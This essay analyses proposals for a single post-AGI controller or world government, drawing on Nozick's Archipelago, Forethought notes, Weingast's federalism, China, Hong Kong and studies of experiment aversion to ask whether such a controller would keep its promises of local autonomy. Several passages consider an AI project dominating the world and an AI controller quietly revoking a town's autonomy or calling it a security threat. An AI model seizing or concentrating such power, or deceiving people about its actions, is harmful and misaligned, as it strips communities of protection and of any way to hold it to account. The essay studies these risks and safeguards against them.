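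Alexander's own argument in the essay suggests how UniGov's powers might grow. He complains that if governments may act against indirect harms, people will argue forever about whether gay marriage or home schooling damages society, and the more powerful side will win. UniGov could face the same kind of argument, because it has to decide what counts as a harm to other communities. If a town's children read about a neighbouring town's way of life and want to move there, for example, UniGov would have to decide whether that was education or an attack on the children's town.

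*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) shows that one culture may take over all communities if they are very open and weak at passing on their values, and that people may be unable to leave if communities are closed and strong at passing them on. Ramsahoye hopes for communities strong enough to stay distinct but open enough for people and ideas to move between them. Towns also need some openness to learn from one another's discoveries, but if they copy everything, they soon have nothing new to teach.

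### Viatopia and a temporary world government

MacAskill's viatopia is less specific. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The society should keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. Its members don't need to know what the best future looks like to do this.

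A footnote gives Nozick's framework and Archipelago as possible examples of viatopia, along with MacAskill's own earlier idea of a "morally exploratory world", where the best societies would win out through people's free choices. Viatopia therefore doesn't require a single controller, and a controller that ranked every town by one fixed goal would fit it badly. But as David Mathers pointed out in a comment, the essay's list of good conditions doesn't include avoiding concentrated power. The list does include enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements, which would be dangerous if the arrangements were bad.

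Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers what happens if one project builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and AI then improves so quickly that the project can dominate the world. The project might give power back, they write, "but that would be the project's choice". They have some weakly held suggestions for making this less dangerous. They suggest that a coalition of democratic governments run the project under a temporary agreement, with fixed voting shares for each country. They also suggest giving countries outside the coalition large benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty.

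The note's case for diversity is mainly about the people in charge. If they hold many moral views, at least some of them will probably be thoughtful, and they can compromise. The note barely covers whether communities would try different laws. A coalition whose members hold many moral views could still impose one housing law on everyone.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a forum copy of the note, gives a simple model of the protection a coalition offers. If each of four leaders has a 20% chance of wanting autocracy, and all four have to agree to it, the risk falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The model assumes that whether one leader wants autocracy is independent of whether the others do. If there is a 5% chance that the same crisis turns all four against democracy, the risk can't be below 5%. And if three of the four can impose autocracy, the risk is 2.7% even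 when the leaders are independent.

### Why would the controller keep its promise?

Suppose a self-governing town bans the controller's AI systems from its schools and courts. Its residents flourish, and people elsewhere start to ask why they need a controller. Self-rule should make discoveries like this possible, but this one also gives the controller a reason to end the town's autonomy.

The political scientist Barry Weingast studied an older version of this problem. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), he observed that a government strong enough to protect people's property is also strong enough to take it. He proposed market-preserving federalism, in which each level of government has defined powers and local governments are mainly responsible for regulating their own economies. Under this system, local governments can't put up trade barriers against one another or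 rely on the centre to bail them out, and the centre can't change the division of powers whenever it likes.

That last condition is the hardest to meet, because writing it into a constitution isn't enough. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Weingast modelled a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups. The ruler can rob one group and stay in power if the other tolerates it. A constitution helps by specifying which acts both groups should resist together. This works because the groups can remove the ruler if they unite. A thousand towns could not remove the controller, even if they all agreed that it had broken its promise.

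The controller might still keep its word out of self-interest. Suppose that each year of free local experiments is worth 1 to it, and that it values each year's benefits at 0.9 times those of the year before. If revoking one town's autonomy would make all the others stop cooperating for good, the controller would lose 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 in total. It will therefore tolerate any town that threatens its aims by less than 9. But the towns' protection weakens as their experiments succeed, because the more the controller learns, the less further experiments are worth to it. Once a year of them is worth only 0.1, it will tolerate only threats smaller than 0.9.

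A more patient controller would be safer. If it valued each year at 0.99 times the one before, it would lose 99 instead of 9. An AI that expects to last for centuries might well be that patient. But the calculation holds only if the other towns find out what happened, and the controller could revoke autonomy quietly or describe the town as a security threat.

A single controller might also tolerate local differences, because a ruler who fears no rivals has less reason to suppress people who are different. *Exit Voice and Empire* (2014) points out that empires ruled many peoples and were sometimes remarkably tolerant. Darius and Alexander, for instance, have a good reputation in Jewish tradition. But successful local self-rule could suggest that the controller is unnecessary, a worry that empires didn't have when they tolerated unfamiliar gods.

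### What happened to local autonomy in China

In *Federalism, Chinese Style* (1995), Gabriella Montinola, Yingyi Qian and Weingast argued that China had developed much of market-preserving federalism without a constitutional guarantee. Local governments had gained their own money and influence, which made it harder for Beijing to reverse course.

Beijing had already started to take back some of the money. Its share of government revenue rose from 22% in 1993 to 56% in 1994, after it replaced a system under which provinces kept much of what they collected. To get the provinces' agreement, Beijing promised to protect the revenue they had received in 1993, which led many to rush to collect more tax before the year ended. They could bargain because Beijing relied on them to collect taxes and run most public services. A controller with AI administrators would not rely on its towns in this way.

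The number of new policy pilots began to fall soon after Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, though other things may have contributed. The pandemic disrupted government in 2020, and a campaign against corruption gave officials a reason to avoid anything unusual. The central government could end up with fewer pilots without breaking any promise, once it approved fewer and local officials noticed that experimenting no longer helped their careers.

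Hong Kong had a much firmer promise. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China agreed that Hong Kong's social and economic systems and way of life would stay unchanged for 50 years after the handover in 1997. In 2020, after huge protests, Beijing imposed a national security law, and the authorities later used it to jail opposition politicians. Beijing maintains that it has kept its promise. Britain could not enforce the treaty, but it offered visas, and well over 100,000 people moved there. Residents of a town under a single controller would have no other government to take them in.

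### Moving to another town under the same ruler

Archipelago's residents can't use their free tickets to leave UniGov, because it has authority over every destination. As Bader puts it, Nozick's framework lets people choose their association but not the "meta-association" that governs every association.

A simple formula shows what movement between towns can and can't reveal. Let a resident's welfare in town *i* be

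*w*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ − *c*

where *q*ᵢ is the quality of the town's own rules and *c* is the harm that the controller does everywhere, perhaps through surveillance. Someone comparing towns *i* and *j* looks at *w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ, which equals *q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ. The harm cancels out. Migration can show which towns have better schools or kinder courts, but the pattern will be the same whether *c* is zero or enormous.

Even for local rules, the fact that people stay is only weak evidence that they prefer the rules they live under. Residents will stay in a worse town unless the other is better by enough to justify the difficulty of moving. Bader makes this point about Nozick's test of utopia, since a community can be stable just because leaving is hard. There is a similar problem with how Nozick used the kibbutzim, Israeli communities that shared their property. In 1978 he said that about 6% of Israeli adults lived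 on them, and he took this as a sign of how many people would choose socialism if they had a decent alternative. But some people may have wanted that life and been unable to leave a job or an elderly parent, and others may have stayed because they were born there.

Alexander has similar doubts. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons. Many threaten to leave for Canada, but Alexander guesses that about one in a thousand goes. Alexander therefore treats Archipelago as a thought experiment and thinks subcultures, especially online ones, are a more practical way to get closer to it.

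A controller could make moving much easier by paying for it and finding people homes and jobs. Migration would then be a better measure of which local rules people prefer. People who disliked the controller itself would still have to persuade it to change. *Exit Voice and Empire* suggests they might prefer this, because changing a dominant group slightly can be more useful than starting again. Talented reformers might then spend their time lobbying the controller instead of founding towns.

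### Trials work best when people stay put

Free movement also makes randomised trials harder to interpret. Suppose a lottery gives some towns a night-time curfew that doesn't affect anyone's income. Each town starts with 500 residents who earn 120 and 500 who earn 80. A fifth of the high earners in the curfew towns dislike the rule and move to towns without it.

| After people move | Average town with the curfew | Average town without it |
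|---|---|---|
| Residents earning 120 | 400 | 600 |
| Residents earning 80 | 500 | 500 |
| Average income | 97.8 | 101.8 |

The curfew seems to lower incomes by about 4, although nobody's income has changed. The controller can correct this by counting people in the towns where they lived at the time of the lottery, and both groups then average 100. But this method measures the effect of being assigned to a curfew town, which isn't quite the effect of living under a curfew. If the curfew reduced each resident's income by 5, the comparison would show a loss of only 4.5, because a tenth of the people assigned to curfew towns had left. The controller could adjust for that in a short trial, but not easily over two generations, because many residents would have been born after the lottery.

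Banning people from moving would give a cleaner result, but it would lose useful evidence. An average of a hundred people left each curfew town, even though the curfew made no difference to their pay. Nozick's filter relies on these departures, which a trial that measured only income would miss.

Self-rule also makes results hard to compare, because towns with different goals share no measure of success. Comparing incomes wouldn't show whether a monastery or a trading port has better laws. Towns with the same goal could still volunteer for a joint trial and be assigned laws by lottery. A few hundred towns would be enough for a useful trial, although the result might not apply to towns that stayed out. The generous version of the proposal therefore keeps some of the statistical power of designed experiments when enough communities share a goal.

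### Do people object to experiments?

Residents might refuse to volunteer even if they would accept any of the policies on trial. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, who often rated an experiment comparing two options as less appropriate than imposing either one on everyone. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. The director could print the steps on doctors' badges, put them on posters, or randomly assign patients to one method or the other to find out which works better.

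Part of the reason seemed to be that people believed a policy needs consent if it applies to half of a population but not if it applies to all of it. Some also thought experts should already know what works. Neither belief fully explained the result.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averages can make people seem averse to experiments when they aren't. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 2, while the other half do the opposite. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone rates the experiment the same as the option they like less, it averages 2. It then looks much less popular than either policy, although nobody objects to randomisation.

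Patrick Heck and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment. In five studies with 1,955 participants, many disapproved of experiments even though they approved of both policies. So some of the aversion is real, but it is unclear how common it is. A reply by Nina Mazar and colleagues (2023) is titled *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*.

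These studies asked about hypothetical experiments by hospitals, companies and governments that people could complain about or avoid. Residents would have better reasons to object to a compulsory trial run by a controller they could not escape. Explaining the benefits of randomisation might persuade people who think experts already know the answer, but it would not address the objection that residents never agreed to be ruled this way.

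### Which safeguards would keep rival powers?

Polycentric government divides authority among many formally independent centres of decision-making. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American cities and their suburbs this way in 1961, when many reformers wanted to merge them. In the 1970s the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police forces in and around Indianapolis. They found that small independent departments generally served their residents at least as well as the large city force served similar neighbourhoods.

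In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems. One condition she identified was that outside governments did not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Larger systems worked in nested layers, with local groups handling local problems. A controller could easily copy the layers and could also respect the right to make rules, but the communities would not be independent if the controller could revoke that right whenever it wanted.

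Temporary authority has a similar weakness. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions expire unless their members reauthorise them. Its model is Intelsat, a US-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements, and its members negotiated permanent ones that took effect in 1973. The members were independent countries that could refuse to sign. If a controller kept governing after its mandate expired, its towns could object but not stop it.

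Ramsahoye proposes an "Internet Government", a virtual parliament in which AI systems represent different cultures. A controller could use it to find views it had missed, but representatives who can only advise would not protect anyone's autonomy. A commenter on the forum copy of the Forethought note wanted governance that could survive as many simultaneous failures as possible. Another commenter proposed training AI on many small computers owned by many people, so that no government or company would control it. If that worked, it would be a safeguard, because the owners could withdraw their computers.

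A coalition would also give a town's autonomy real protection if every member could veto revoking it and could defend that veto. But vetoes block good decisions too. Suppose a town starts enslaving some of its residents, and each of four members has an independent 90% chance of supporting a rescue. The chance that all four support it is only about 66%.

The controller might instead try to bind itself. People can't see a human ruler's intentions, but they might one day be able to inspect an AI and confirm that it will never revoke a town's autonomy. This wouldn't work in the arrangement that Forethought's note considers most obvious, because the project's governing board could change the AI's constitution. If neither the board nor the AI could change the constitution, the towns would be safe from both, and the controller would no longer have final authority over them.

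The safeguards that would survive the controller changing its mind all leave someone else with power it can't take back. For example, if the Forethought note's assurances left countries outside the coalition with only a written promise, those countries would be in Hong Kong's position. With their own armies, courts and advanced AI, they could refuse the coalition's laws and take in people who wanted to leave it. But they could also start wars or build dangerous weapons, and preventing that is the main reason anyone would want a single controller.
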